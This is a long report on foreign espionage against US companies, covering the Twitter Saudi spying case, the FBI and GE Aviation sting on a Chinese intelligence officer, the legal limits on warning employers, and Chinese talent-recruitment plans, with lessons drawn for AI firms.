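The FBI didn't interview Abouammo until October 2018. In the meantime he collected the third $100,000, seven weeks after Alzabarah fled, and went on asking former colleagues to verify Saudi officials' accounts until at least March 2016. The FBI acted when it learned that The New York Times was about to reveal the investigation, and two agents flew to Seattle the night before the article appeared. Abouammo told them that the watch was worth about $500 and that he had an invoice for consulting work. He went upstairs to get the invoice and e-mailed them one about half an hour later. The file's metadata showed that he had just created it.

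Prosecutors charged Abouammo under section 951 of the federal criminal code rather than with either of the trade secret crimes. Section 951 makes it a crime to act in the United States as an agent of a foreign government without first notifying the attorney general. For this charge, they had to prove that he had agreed to work under Saudi direction or control, but not that the data was a trade secret. In August 2022 a jury convicted him on this count and five others, including fraud, money laundering and falsifying a record, and acquitted him on five more. The judge sentenced him to 42 months in prison. The Ninth Circuit upheld the convictions in December 2024 but ordered a new sentencing because the trial court had used an outdated measure of the victims' losses, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Twitter Staffer Gets Sentence Thrown Out in Saudi Spying Case* (2024) explains. He left prison in June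 2025.

The Supreme Court agreed to decide only whether a San Francisco jury could try him for faking an invoice in Seattle. On 11 June 2026 it ruled unanimously that the jury could not. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that the crime is complete once the person falsifies the document, so the trial belongs where that happened rather than where the investigation is based, according to the Defender Services Office's *SCOTUS* (2026). The ruling left his other convictions in place, including the one for acting as a Saudi agent, as Star-Telegram's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee's obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* notes.

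### What a warning can cost

Once the FBI tells a company about a suspect, the FBI has little control over what happens next. Managers may confront him or start to treat him differently. He may then delete files or leave the country. He and his handler may also work out how the government found them. If two men talk over an open phone line and the employer challenges one of them soon afterwards, they will suspect the phone. If the foreign service then changes its methods, US intelligence can lose far more than one case. If the FBI stays silent, it protects the source and the investigation, but the suspect keeps his access. This is particularly harmful to an AI company because a stolen training method, unlike a stolen password, can't be changed to make it useless to a rival.

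The FBI's request to keep quiet did not legally bind Twitter. A court can order a company not to reveal that it has received a warrant or subpoena for a user's records, but such an order would not require the company to leave an employee's access in place. Close cooperation also carries a legal risk. A private employer can generally search its own systems without a warrant, but if it does so at the FBI's direction, a judge may treat it as acting for the government and exclude what it finds. With enough trust, a company and the FBI can run an operation together, as GE Aviation and the FBI later did against a Chinese intelligence officer.

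### What US officials may tell an employer

Several sets of rules govern what officials can say, each covering a different kind of information, and none flatly prohibits warning an employer.

Classification is the first limit on what officials can tell an employer, because tips about spies often come from intelligence agencies. Under Executive Order 13526, the classification order in force when the FBI went to Twitter, officials could give classified information only to people who had been found eligible by the government, had signed a nondisclosure agreement and needed to know the information. Twitter's lawyers would ordinarily have met none of these conditions. A separate statute makes it a crime to reveal communications intelligence, such as an intercepted call, to an unauthorized person.

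In an emergency, the order let the head of an agency, or a designee, disclose classified information to people without clearances when this was necessary to respond to an imminent threat to life or "in defense of the homeland". They had to reveal as little as possible to as few people as possible, and the information stayed classified. The theft of company data would rarely qualify. Ordinarily, the agency that produced the intelligence approves an unclassified version, which could say that an engineer is looking up accounts for a foreign government without revealing how US intelligence knows. The FBI may therefore need another agency's permission before it can warn anyone.

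Under the Privacy Act of 1974, an agency can't disclose a record about someone from a system that it searches by name without that person's written consent, unless an exception applies. The Act protects only US citizens and permanent residents, so it covered Abouammo, a citizen, but not Alzabarah, who was in the country on a work visa that Twitter had sponsored. The most useful exception is for "routine uses", which an agency must announce in advance and which must be compatible with its reason for collecting the information. The FBI has announced broad ones, including disclosures needed to get someone's cooperation. With some care, the FBI could have named either man to Twitter.

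Grand jury secrecy is stricter but covers less. Once prosecutors are using a grand jury, the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure forbid them, and the agents helping them, to reveal what happens in front of it. They may share foreign intelligence from it with other government officials, but there is no similar exception for an employer. Agents can still pass on what they learned independently, from an informant or by following a suspect. The rule also doesn't bind witnesses, so a company that receives a grand jury subpoena can usually discuss it unless a court has ordered otherwise.

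The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act governs material from national security wiretaps. Officials may use and disclose it only for lawful purposes, and information about Americans only under court-approved "minimization" procedures, which limit who may see it. These procedures can allow warnings to private bodies. Anything that officials pass on for law enforcement must carry a notice that no one may use it in a criminal case without the attorney general's advance approval, and prosecutors who do use it must tell the defendant about the surveillance. An investigator who hopes for a trial therefore has reason to say little and to rebuild the case from other evidence. Wu's complaint relies on phone records, airline records and court-approved searches, and mentions no intelligence intercepts.

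The FBI's internal rules are more permissive than any of these. The attorney general's 2008 guidelines let the bureau share information when necessary to protect people or property, prevent a crime or a threat to national security, or obtain information for an investigation. A warning to Twitter could have qualified on all of these grounds. Sharing must still be lawful and respect any conditions set by the agency that supplied the information. But the guidelines, like the practice of the 1990s, permit a warning without requiring one.

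### Why the duty to warn doesn't help

US intelligence agencies have a duty to warn, set out in a July 2015 directive from the director of national intelligence. An agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victim or whoever is responsible for protecting them, whether or not the victim is American. The agency can waive the duty on several grounds, including danger to its sources and methods.

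The directive doesn't cover theft. An agency would have to consider warning an executive whom a foreign service planned to kidnap, but not one whom it planned to befriend to obtain company secrets. This distinction is defensible because death can't be compensated, threats to life are few enough to handle one by one, and attempts to obtain commercial secrets are so common that a duty to report each one would constantly expose sources. The Twitter case is harder to classify because stolen data could lead to torture. Even so, a list of accounts that an engineer had opened probably wouldn't, on its own, be specific information about an impending attack on any one user.

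The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which became law about two weeks after Alzabarah fled, wouldn't have helped either. Congress wrote it to encourage the government and companies to exchange "cyber threat indicators", technical information such as signs of malicious software, weaknesses in a system, or ways of tricking a user into letting an intruder in. Before sharing an indicator, the government or company had to remove personal information not directly related to the threat. The pattern of bulk searches in Twitter's logs might have counted as an indicator, but the suspicion that a particular engineer was working for Binasaker would not, because it concerned a person's loyalties rather than an attack on a system.

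### The British rule on employment

In Britain, section 2 of the Security Service Act 1989 lets MI5 disclose information only as far as its own functions require, or to prevent or detect serious crime, or for criminal proceedings. MI5 also must not disclose information for use in deciding whether someone should be hired or kept on, except under provisions that a secretary of state has approved. Parliament had a recent example of the danger from 1985, when The Observer revealed that MI5 was secretly vetting BBC staff.

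MI5 could therefore tell a British company that a Saudi official was trying to get at its users' data. It would have to follow the approved provisions if it named an engineer so that managers could decide whether to keep him. The distinction is sensible in principle but hard to maintain, because a company that learns an engineer's name in order to protect its data will soon be deciding whether to keep him.

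### Acting on a vague warning

Once officials remove whatever could identify a source, a warning may contain little information. Suppose Helen, the fictional engineer who sold her team's results to a sham consultancy, works on a training team of 30 people, four of them born in China. The FBI tells her company that a foreign government has someone on that team. Nobody suspects Helen. If managers question only the four employees born in China, or quietly take them off sensitive work, they will miss Helen and probably break the law.

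Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 staff to discriminate by race or national origin, and a vague tip from the FBI is not a defense. The Act's national security exception applies only where a government security program sets requirements for the job and the person doesn't meet them, so it covers a defense contractor whose engineer loses a clearance, but not an AI company with no classified work. Immigration law also bars most employers from hiring or firing people because of their citizenship status. People on temporary work visas, like Alzabarah, generally can't claim that protection, but he could still have complained of national origin discrimination. Britain's Equality Act 2010 has a wider exception for whatever is proportionate to safeguard national security, but managers would struggle to show that suspecting everyone from one country is proportionate.

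The company has many lawful options if it focuses on conduct. It can check the whole team's access records against the same criteria if its policies tell staff that it monitors its systems. It can cut permissions back to what each job requires and ask anyone with unexplained downloads to explain them. In most US states it can also suspend or dismiss an employee without proving misconduct, unless the real reason is prohibited or a contract says otherwise. Federal law mostly bars private employers from using lie detectors. They can request a test during an investigation into a specific loss, including industrial espionage, but only of someone who had access and whom they reasonably suspect, and many states add restrictions. Managers should also be careful whom they tell about their suspicions, because an employee they wrongly call a spy may sue for defamation.

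Twitter was in a much better position than Helen's company. It had a suspect's name and a set of logs, and it could dismiss Alzabarah for breaking its rules on user data without deciding whether he was a spy. Helen's company might find nothing in its logs, because she was selling what she remembered.

### Cleared officers and unclassified summaries

One proposal is to give each important AI company a security officer with a clearance, who could hear the classified details and help the FBI decide how to respond. The government already clears some staff at companies that run critical infrastructure. At Twitter, such an officer might have asked on the first day what would happen if the engineer fled, and proposed a way to cut off his access quietly.

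Afterwards, the officer can't repeat the details to an uncleared chief executive, personnel manager or lawyer, who must then take a serious step against an employee on the officer's word alone. Knowing of a danger they can't explain also divides the officer's loyalties, and colleagues may start to see them as the government's agent inside the company. Clearances take time and usually require citizenship, and a startup with 20 staff is unlikely to have anyone to put forward.

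Unclassified summaries reach more companies. An agency could write a short version of each relevant report at the outset, with instructions for the recipient, so that nobody has to negotiate the wording while a suspect is still downloading files. Intelligence officers object that several summaries, each harmless alone, may together reveal a source. Companies complain of too little detail, and security chiefs were already asking in the 1990s for specifics that general briefings left out. A summary that identifies a team but describes no conduct may be worse than none, because managers may try to guess whom to suspect. It would be more useful to describe behavior the company could look for, such as an engineer searching user records in bulk, even if the summary left out the country and the suspect's name.

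Neither proposal specifies who decides when to confront the suspect. The FBI and the company could agree on that before sharing any names, including who may cut off access, how much notice the FBI gets, and how long the company will wait. Prosecutors may dislike a deadline, and a company's lawyers may refuse any delay that exposes its users. It would still be better for them to argue about this before the warning than on the day the company confronts the engineer.

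## The GE Aviation operation against a Chinese intelligence officer

Two years after the warning to Twitter, the FBI told GE Aviation, which makes jet engines near Cincinnati, about one of its engineers, whom a Chinese intelligence officer had targeted. This time the company and the FBI worked together to approach the engineer. With his help, they lured the officer to Brussels, where Belgian police arrested him.

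### Lectures in Nanjing

Yanjun Xu joined the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's foreign intelligence service, in 2003. He rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu branch, where his job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Appeals judge Davis (2024) describes his method in *United States v. Yanjun Xu*. From 2013, Xu and his colleagues invited engineers from foreign companies, usually people with ties to China, to lecture there. Before each visit, Xu briefed experts from state-owned aviation firms or a Nanjing university on the desired technology. The experts then met the guest and afterwards judged what the information was worth and what to ask for next. Xu, posing as a science association official named Qu Hui, paid the guest's travel costs and a fee. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*,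 he also worked with MSS colleagues who hacked or copied computers that guests left in their hotel rooms while at dinner.

The officer tailored his favors to each person. The New York Times' *The Daring Ruse That Exposed China’s Campaign to Steal American Secrets* (2023) reports that he arranged help for the parents of a Fokker engineer after they lost their home to a development project. Arthur Gau, an engineer at Honeywell, accepted $5,000 and a plane ticket for a lecture in 2017. Gau later admitted that some of his slides contained proprietary material, and pleaded guilty to exporting controlled information without a license.

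David Zheng of GE Aviation designed the cases that surround an engine's fan blades. In March 2017 Chen Feng, an official at the Nanjing university, contacted him on LinkedIn and invited him to speak. Zheng, who had once wanted to be a professor, felt honored. He didn't ask GE for permission because he knew it would refuse. He warned Chen that he couldn't discuss GE's proprietary work, but on 25 May he copied five export-controlled GE training files to his own laptop to help prepare his slides.

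Zheng met Xu and gave the talk on 2 June, and Chen handed him $3,500 in cash. When the projector had problems, Zheng let someone from the university plug a USB drive into the laptop that held the files. Prosecutors later said he had shared no protected information. *How the Cincinnati FBI cracked the Chinese spy case at GE Aviation*, from the local television station WCPO, reported that it was unclear from court records whether any files had left the laptop that day.

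### The interview at GE

Officials have never explained how the FBI learned of the trip. In SpyCast's *Tricked and Extradited* (2026), an interview with the FBI case agent Bradley Hull, the host says US officials found Zheng carrying thousands of dollars on his way home. That may have started the case, or they may have searched him because the FBI was already interested. Either way, GE didn't discover it. According to WCPO's *GE Aviation leaders testify against accused Chinese spy* (2021), the company's head of cyber security testified that the FBI alerted GE in 2017 and that the two then ran parallel investigations.

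On 1 November 2017, GE avoided singling Zheng out by telling everyone in his group to hand over their removable disks, and later their laptops, for a computer security review. Around noon the company called him to a meeting, where its security staff asked about his trip while the FBI secretly watched and listened. He said he had been seeing friends and family. Two FBI agents then came in, let him repeat the story, and confronted him with evidence that he had visited the university. Other agents were searching his home and car.

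The interview lasted nearly eight hours. Late in the afternoon, Hull told Zheng that the FBI would not recommend charges if he helped it pursue the people who had targeted him. Zheng had lied to federal agents, which is a crime, and could also have faced charges over the export-controlled files. He agreed, and later signed a non-prosecution agreement.

### What GE gave him to send

Xu had used two e-mail addresses that were also the Apple IDs for iPhones. Agents used search warrants to obtain the phones' iCloud backups, which contained photographs of his identity card and pay stubs, his MSS work history, and a calendar that he used as a diary. The diary was full of complaints about his boss, so Hull's team invented an overbearing boss for Zheng. This encouraged Xu to sympathize with Zheng and gave the team an excuse whenever the plan had to change.

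Zheng first offered to give another lecture around Chinese New Year. Hull had chosen the holiday because the university would be empty, and Chen passed Zheng on to Xu as expected. The FBI wrote a long script for the messages, with branches for Xu's possible replies. The Justice Department later said the FBI had taken over the correspondence, posing as Zheng, but an agent told The New York Times that Zheng typed every message and that the team relied on his judgment about phrasing.

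On 23 January 2018 Zheng, who had been on unpaid leave for more than two months, wrote that he had heard talk of layoffs and was collecting as much information as he could. Xu asked for the specifications and design process for a fan case. GE supplied a two-page document, altered to contain nothing of real value, with a label warning that the information was proprietary. The label would make it harder for Xu to claim he had thought the document was public.

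Xu replied with a list of "domestic requirements". On 5 February he asked for a list of the files on Zheng's work laptop and explained how to make one. GE removed everything sensitive from the list before Zheng sent it. According to the US attorney in Cincinnati, GE's experts approved every document and message in advance. Xu never received a real secret, but prosecutors charged him with attempt and conspiracy, which didn't require that he receive one.

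### Easter in Brussels

Two days later Zheng canceled the trip to China, saying his boss was sending him to France. Xu suggested meeting in Europe and asked him to bring the laptop. Hull says Xu planned to collect it in Amsterdam, keep it for a week and return it in Paris.

The FBI needed a country that would arrest Xu and hand him over. It thought France probably wouldn't agree. Belgium was willing, and its economic espionage law resembled the American one, which would help with extradition. Xu had already flown to Amsterdam when Zheng said his boss expected the whole team at an Easter lunch in Brussels. Xu had permission to visit France and the Netherlands but not Belgium, so he swore at Zheng, but he eventually gave in. FBI employees from the US embassy went to a real brunch, pretending to be the GE team in case the MSS was watching.

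On 1 April, Belgian officers spotted Xu in the city center but lost him in the crowd. He came back to photograph the café where he was due to meet Zheng, and four plainclothes officers arrested him and a colleague. Xu had $7,000 in envelopes, blank memory cards, an empty hard drive, and photographs of Zheng and his family. Someone remotely wiped the colleague's phone soon after the arrest, before the FBI could read it.

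### Trial and exchange

Belgium extradited Xu on 9 October 2018. China accused US authorities of "making something out of thin air", according to DW's *US indicts Chinese spy over aviation secrets* (2018). The pandemic and five terabytes of data in Mandarin delayed the trial until October 2021.

Much of the evidence came from Xu's phone. Jurors saw his messages, his diary and a handwritten list of questions about GE's fan blades. They also heard about a recording in which he told Chinese engineers that experts abroad couldn't easily take large batches of material because their companies' security was tight. Other messages linked him to malware planted on a laptop belonging to the French engine maker Safran. A former CIA counterintelligence chief explained how Xu's dealings with Zheng matched the usual recruitment cycle.

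The defense argued that Xu had wanted an academic exchange and that the FBI had trapped him, but it called no witnesses. That account was hard to reconcile with his false name, his advice to Zheng not to use GE e-mail, and his request for a meeting place where colleagues wouldn't see them. On 5 November the jury convicted him on all four counts of attempting and conspiring to commit economic espionage and trade secret theft.

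In November 2022 the judge sentenced him to 20 years. For the sentencing calculation, the judge estimated the intended loss at about $50 million, assuming that a Chinese competitor would have taken 1 percent of GE's engine business for one year. Hull cites a GE estimate of $1.42 billion for the work and testing behind the information on the laptop. The judge's figure measures lost profit, so a company can make the same theft look 28 times as large by reporting the cost of creating the information instead.

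The appeals court upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2024. On 22 November, President Biden granted clemency to Xu and two other Chinese nationals in exchange for three Americans held in China, as Fox News reported. Xu had been in custody for less than seven years.

The operation's other results outlasted his release. The evidence led investigators to Gau and helped convict Ji Chaoqun, an agent of Xu's who had joined the US Army. In a 2022 speech reprinted in Politicsweb's *FBI and Mi5's warning of Chinese spying in and against the West*, MI5 said it had worked with people targeted in Britain to reduce the risk until the FBI could act. Hull also valued the case for outreach, because companies had often asked him for an example of the threat he was describing. In June 2026 he knew of no other case like it.

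### Could an AI company do the same?

To arrest Xu, the FBI had to identify him, which it did through search warrants and his carelessness with his phone. No company could have done that for itself. The FBI also needed him to travel, and he had to come in person for the laptop he wanted. The man who buys papers from Helen, the fictional AI engineer, can do everything from his desk. If she cooperated, she could help the FBI learn what he wants, but it might never get close enough to arrest him.

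GE had security staff who could question an employee and keep the reason secret, and specialists who could alter a document so that it was useless but still looked real. It also builds military engines, so it was used to working with federal agencies. The largest AI companies, which have been hiring from US intelligence, could probably assemble such a team. A startup with 20 people would have to take a researcher off her work to write the fakes, and everyone would notice an absent colleague. Convincing fakes may also be harder to produce in AI, because a rival could test a false training method on a small model within days, whereas testing a jet engine part takes expensive equipment.

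A long operation doesn't have to leave a company's files exposed. Five months passed between Zheng's first interview and Xu's arrest, and a training method can lose much of its value in that time. But GE had taken Zheng's laptop and sent him home on the first day, and only Xu believed he still had access. Twitter might have limited the damage in the same way if its engineer had agreed to cooperate. Watching an employee who doesn't know he is under suspicion is riskier. In a separate GE case, described in E&E News' *Were GE trade secrets hidden in photo headed for China?*, security staff found encrypted files on an engineer's computer and monitored it instead of confronting him. According to the government, they later caught him transferring files.

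A company may still not want to take part. Hull says many companies he has warned about an employee ask for the name, fire the person and thank him. That is understandable, because the employer pays for much of the work, while every company the officer targets benefits from his arrest. Hull answers that a company that simply fires the employee will never know how much it lost. He has an interest in persuading companies to cooperate, but his point is sound, because GE couldn't have read Xu's diary on its own.

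### What happened to Zheng

GE fired Zheng about three months after the searches, while he was still helping the FBI. WCPO's *I know spying when I see it and this is spying* reports his testimony that he had lost a job paying $130,000 a year and earned money delivering food. His agreement with prosecutors barred him from ever working in aviation again. An FBI affidavit from February 2018 still described him as under investigation. The affidavit was supposed to be sealed, but KTNV's *Chinese spy sentenced to 20 years in federal prison* (2022) reports that it appeared on the federal courts' website by mistake and journalists downloaded it. Zheng has since found work in another field. He told The New York Times that he bore the consequences of accepting the invitation without consulting his employer.

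The FBI found Zheng, and he lied before he cooperated, so his case is poor evidence of how GE would have treated someone who reported the LinkedIn message on the day it arrived. His former colleagues may not make that distinction, because they know that he helped catch a spy and lost his career.

Reporting the approach would have been easiest for the employee in March 2017, before he had copied any files or taken any money. Even then, he would probably have lost a free trip home and an honor he wanted, because he expected GE to refuse permission. Companies can make reporting easier by treating a report of an approach separately from a request to accept the invitation, and by promising not to punish employees who report promptly. They could also sometimes approve the trip, provided the employee takes only slides the company has checked, on a laptop that holds nothing else.

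Someone who has already made a mistake needs a different kind of assurance. An employer can promise to take an early confession into account in deciding on discipline, but only prosecutors can promise not to bring charges. The company's lawyer represents the company, so the employee would be wise to see his own lawyer first. Confessing is riskier for the many AI researchers on work visas, who may have only about 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor or leave the country. A company could keep paying an employee while he cooperates. Defense lawyers would say the company was buying his testimony, but they can already say that about an agreement that keeps him out of prison.

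An employee can also stop replying, as a Boeing computer specialist whom Xu had courted did once he realized that Xu wanted something other than his professional expertise. He later testified under an alias. The New York Times doesn't mention him reporting the contact to Boeing or the FBI at the time, and investigators found his exchanges with Xu in the iCloud backup. Breaking off contact protected him and his employer, but it didn't alert other engineers Xu might approach.

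## Chinese talent-recruitment plans and the late official warning

The Chinese intelligence officer who courted GE's engineer used a false name and an invented post, but Chinese state bodies have recruited far more experts openly, through talent-recruitment plans. These state-backed schemes offer money, posts or start-up funds to experts who bring their knowledge to the sponsoring country. The best known of more than 200 Chinese schemes, the Thousand Talents Plan, started in 2008 with a target of 2,000 people. By 2017 it had recruited more than 7,000, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2021), the transcript of a 2019 hearing. Khang (2025), in testimony to a congressional commission, put the total for all national and local plans between 2008 and 2016 at 60,000 or more. These figures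 don't show how many recruits brought anything that belonged to someone else.

The plan was public from the start, yet the FBI took about ten years to organize a national response to it.

### What recruits sign

Experts can apply to a plan themselves, as the former Google engineer Linwei Ding did, or a recruiter can approach them. *Safeguarding Academia*, a bulletin for universities that the US counterintelligence center published in August 2025, describes one offer to a materials expert at a US government laboratory. A government-backed center in China offered the expert $550,000 a year for research, subsidized housing and free schooling for the family.

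The bulletin also gives the terms that James Patrick Lewis, a physicist at West Virginia University, accepted in July 2017. The Chinese Academy of Sciences would employ him as a professor for at least three years, and he would spend at least nine months of each year there. He would get a salary of 600,000 yuan (about $86,000), a living subsidy of 1 million yuan and a research subsidy of 4 million yuan. In return, he would publish in good journals and train the academy's students. The center writes that such plans reward people for stealing proprietary information, but the terms it lists for Lewis don't mention such information.

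At the Senate hearing, the subcommittee's chairman, Rob Portman, displayed a contract with more troubling clauses. The recruit had to obey Chinese law, stay out of China's internal affairs, and bring in one or two postdoctoral researchers a year. The Chinese institution would own the patents and copyrights, and the recruit could not disclose the contract to unrelated parties without consent.

Much of this would be normal in a contract for someone's only job. Employers everywhere expect staff to obey local law, and most own what their staff invent. These terms cause problems when the recruit keeps a post in the United States, because two institutions may then claim the same invention, and the secrecy clause bars the recruit from telling the American institution.

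Some recruits ran what the senators called shadow labs in China, which did nearly the same research as the recruits' American laboratories. Michael Lauer of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, said the Chinese side could learn of results before anyone else and avoid repeating mistakes. Many American institutions did not know that their professors had laboratories in China until the government asked. An AI engineer would not need a laboratory, since she could advise a second research team by video call in the evenings.

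This is why part-time plans troubled the US government much more than full-time ones, as the National Academies' *International Talent Programs in the Changing Global Environment* (2024) explains. A researcher who moves to China permanently takes what she knows once, while one who goes back and forth can bring new knowledge on every trip.

### New names for the same offer

In October 2018, as American scrutiny grew, the Chinese government removed references to the Thousand Talents Plan and the names of its members from the internet, but it kept recruiting. A Reuters investigation carried by The Japan Times (2023), based on three unnamed sources and more than 500 government documents, found that China had revived the plan under a new name about two years later. Recruits typically received signing bonuses of 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help buying a home. The Ministry of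 Industry and Information Technology oversees the main replacement, Qiming, according to Tech Wire Asia's *Chip war*.

Qiming favors people whom AI and chip companies also want to hire. The South China Morning Post's *Tech war* reports that, according to one Reuters source, most successful applicants had studied at top US universities and held at least one PhD. Thousands had applied, but Reuters couldn't establish how many Qiming had taken. For AI, the most recent evidence is from Strider, a company that sells intelligence on risks of this kind. Its *The PRC’s 15th Five-Year Plan* describes a proposed "New Thousand Talents Program" in Beijing for 1,000 leading scientists, mostly from the United States and Europe, in fields including AI.

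Some offers hide who is paying. The US counterintelligence center describes a front for the Chinese military, set up as a South Korean consulting firm, that advertised for American semiconductor experts on behalf of unnamed clients at more than $300 an hour.

A $700,000 bonus is several years' pay for a young academic. It may not tempt a senior researcher at a leading AI company, but a university chair, a large laboratory or money to found a company might.

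### When joining becomes a crime

John Brown, then head of the FBI's Counterintelligence Division, told the senators that merely taking part in a talent plan is not illegal. If Helen, the fictional AI engineer, resigns and moves to Shanghai for a talent-plan post at a state university, she commits no crime by joining the plan, as long as she takes none of her employer's trade secrets and no technology that US export rules control. Engineers make such moves openly. The South China Morning Post reported that Kong Long, who had designed wireless chips at Apple for more than seven years, joined Fudan University in Shanghai, which listed him on its website.

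If Helen instead keeps her job in California and secretly takes the Shanghai post, she has probably broken her employment contract. That is normally a matter between her and the company, but it can become fraud if she lies to get paid for work she isn't doing. Lewis, for example, asked his university to release him from teaching in the fall of 2018 to look after a new baby, then spent all but three weeks of the semester in China while the baby stayed in the United States. In 2020 he pleaded guilty to a fraud that had brought him $20,189 in salary.

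Lying to the government about ties to a talent plan is a separate crime. Charles Lieber, who chaired Harvard's chemistry department, had a Thousand Talents contract worth up to $50,000 a month, plus living expenses and about $1.5 million for joint research in Wuhan. His Harvard group was also doing more than $15 million of research for US agencies. In December 2021 a jury convicted him of lying to federal authorities about his links to the plan and of failing to report income from it. He served two days in prison and six months of home confinement. In April 2025 he took a full-time post at a graduate school in Shenzhen.

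Helen's company has no federal grants, so she would have no government form on which to declare the Shanghai post. It would still be a crime for her to lie about the post if an FBI agent asked. If she took her company's training methods with her, prosecutors could find economic espionage easier to prove than in the sham consultancy case, because she would know that her new employer belonged to the Chinese state.

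### Ten years to a warning

The Senate subcommittee spent eight months examining how seven federal bodies, including the FBI, the State Department and the main science-funding agencies, had responded to the plans. *Carper, Portman Bipartisan Report Reveals Lack of Federal Response to China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2019), a press release from the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee, lists the findings. China announced its recruitment drive in 2008, but FBI headquarters did not take over the response from the field office in New Haven, Connecticut, until mid-2018. The FBI also took nearly two years to coordinate the release of information about likely participants to the agencies that award research grants. It still had no effective national strategy for warning universities, government laboratories and the public.

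The delay was damaging because the evidence had been easy to find. For most of the decade, anyone who read Chinese could look up members' names online. Headquarters took over only months before the names disappeared. At the hearing, Brown said the FBI needed other ways to find members, which he would describe only in private.

He didn't dispute the main finding. "We absolutely should have been faster", he told the senators. He said agents had been working on the plans since 2008 but that the extent of the threat became clear only in 2015, after which the FBI moved the work to headquarters. That leaves about three years unexplained. He also said the FBI had nearly doubled the staff of the unit that dealt with talent plans, set up a counterintelligence task force in each of its 56 field offices, and created an office to coordinate its messages. Since June 2018 it had been working with the three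 largest university associations.

Senator Mitt Romney raised a problem that more staff and better coordination would not solve. FBI agents had recently briefed Utah's governor and legislators on the threat, and Romney said he heard afterwards that the briefing was very interesting but did not tell people what the FBI wanted them to do. The audience believed in the threat but feared that almost anything they did would look like ethnic profiling. Companies in the 1990s had a different complaint, that briefings lacked detail about the threat itself.

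Seeing the contracts would have helped employers know what to ask about. For that reason, Rebecca Keiser, the National Science Foundation's witness, valued the subcommittee's decision to publish examples. But Portman said the science agencies had been unwilling to give the subcommittee more contracts and that, in the subcommittee's experience, the FBI had discouraged them from doing so. Brown said he would look into it. Among other things, the subcommittee recommended that agencies declassify more information about the plans and that the FBI provide threat information people could act on.

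The senators were mainly concerned with taxpayer-funded research. For the private sector, they recommended further investigation, including of the venture capital contests and entrepreneurial programs that China uses to find recruits.

### The China Initiative and trust in the FBI

By then the Justice Department had begun to prosecute. It launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 and ended it on 23 February 2022. Matthew Olsen, head of its National Security Division, announced that day that a review had found the initiative was "not the right approach", according to the law firm Skadden (2022). *MIT Technology Review* counted at least 150 defendants in 77 cases, AAJA Voices reports. An analysis in the South China Morning Post found that prosecutors alleged economic espionage in only 20 percent of the cases and claimed in just three that secrets had reached Chinese agents. The department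 replied that there was no definition of a China Initiative case, so these figures depend partly on which cases each analyst included.

The cases against academics did the most damage to outreach. According to Law360's *'Overheated'*, prosecutors indicted nearly two dozen academics, the overwhelming majority for errors on government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators, and more of the cases ended in dismissal than in conviction. In one group of five cases, prosecutors dropped the charges after FBI analysts wrote that a civilian link to the Chinese military was an unreliable sign that someone was hiding something, and an even weaker sign of technology transfer. The Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021) describes the analysts' reports. It also quotes a man who had counseled as many as ten of the targeted researchers and said that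 almost all of them had been fired or pressed to leave.

Even failing to disclose a post at a Chinese university was not necessarily fraud. A judge acquitted Franklin Tao, a University of Kansas chemist, of defrauding two federal agencies by not disclosing such a post, because prosecutors hadn't shown that he schemed to deprive the agencies or the university of anything (Thomas, 2022, *‘China Initiative’ Prosecutions Winding Down*).

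A researcher who followed these cases had a practical reason to avoid the FBI. If she had once left a Chinese appointment off a form, a friendly conversation with an agent could lead to a false statement charge, and any competent lawyer would have told her to say nothing. Olsen seems to have accepted that the initiative did this kind of harm. In *Countering Nation-State Threats* (2022), the speech that ended it, he said that the "erosion of trust" could alienate the communities that the Chinese government targets, as quoted in NextShark's *Justice Department ends Trump administration’s ‘China Initiative’ amid anti-Asian claims*. According to the public radio station WFDD (2022), he had also heard that the prosecutions could create a "chilling atmosphere" for scientists.

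This is good evidence that trust suffered, since Olsen had no reason to exaggerate his own department's failings, but it doesn't show how many people declined to report an approach or talk to an agent. Some of the distrust appeared early. At the 2019 hearing, Senator Tom Carper mentioned a university president who had taken the FBI's outreach as an improper instruction to spy on foreign-born students. Brown answered that the FBI had no such intention and that universities were becoming more willing to work with it.

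The initiative's defenders argue that its focus matched the threat. Grassley (2022), the senior Republican on the Senate Judiciary Committee, protested to Olsen that 80 percent of the department's economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state. Olsen himself believed that "genuine national security concerns" had driven the initiative. Officials also denied choosing targets by ethnicity, and Lauer testified that some of the worst cases NIH had found involved scientists who were not of Chinese descent.

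Grassley's figure strongly supports investigating theft on China's behalf, but it offers much weaker support for criminal charges over grant forms, which NIH was already handling through the scientists' institutions. By late 2019, NIH was looking into more than 140 scientists and had contacted over 70 institutions, some of which removed people from grants or dismissed them. The law review study *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”* found that Chinese and other Asian defendants in espionage cases were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. The study acknowledges that some causes of such disparities may be benign, but that may not reassure a Shanghai-born engineer who is deciding whether to call the FBI.

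### What an AI employer can ask

Universities now have fairly detailed rules because the government funds so much of their research. Scientists must declare outside support when they apply for federal grants, and may have to stay out of "malign" foreign talent programs to take part in federally funded projects. In the second half of 2024, three universities each paid between about $300,000 and $700,000 to settle with the government after failing to disclose foreign funding.

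The government offers companies only advice. ODNI lists an April 2026 bulletin on "non-traditional collectors", people who are not intelligence officers but gather information that a foreign government wants, along with its startup bulletin and the Secure Innovation guidance. None of this requires an AI company without federal money to ask its staff about talent plans, or the staff to answer. Yet *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025), a report by the think tank ITIF, treats insiders at companies as the most damaging route for Chinese theft. ITIF argues that China has used talent plans to obtain trade secrets through engineers at US firms, and that changed priorities at the FBI have weakened the bureau's ability to stop this.

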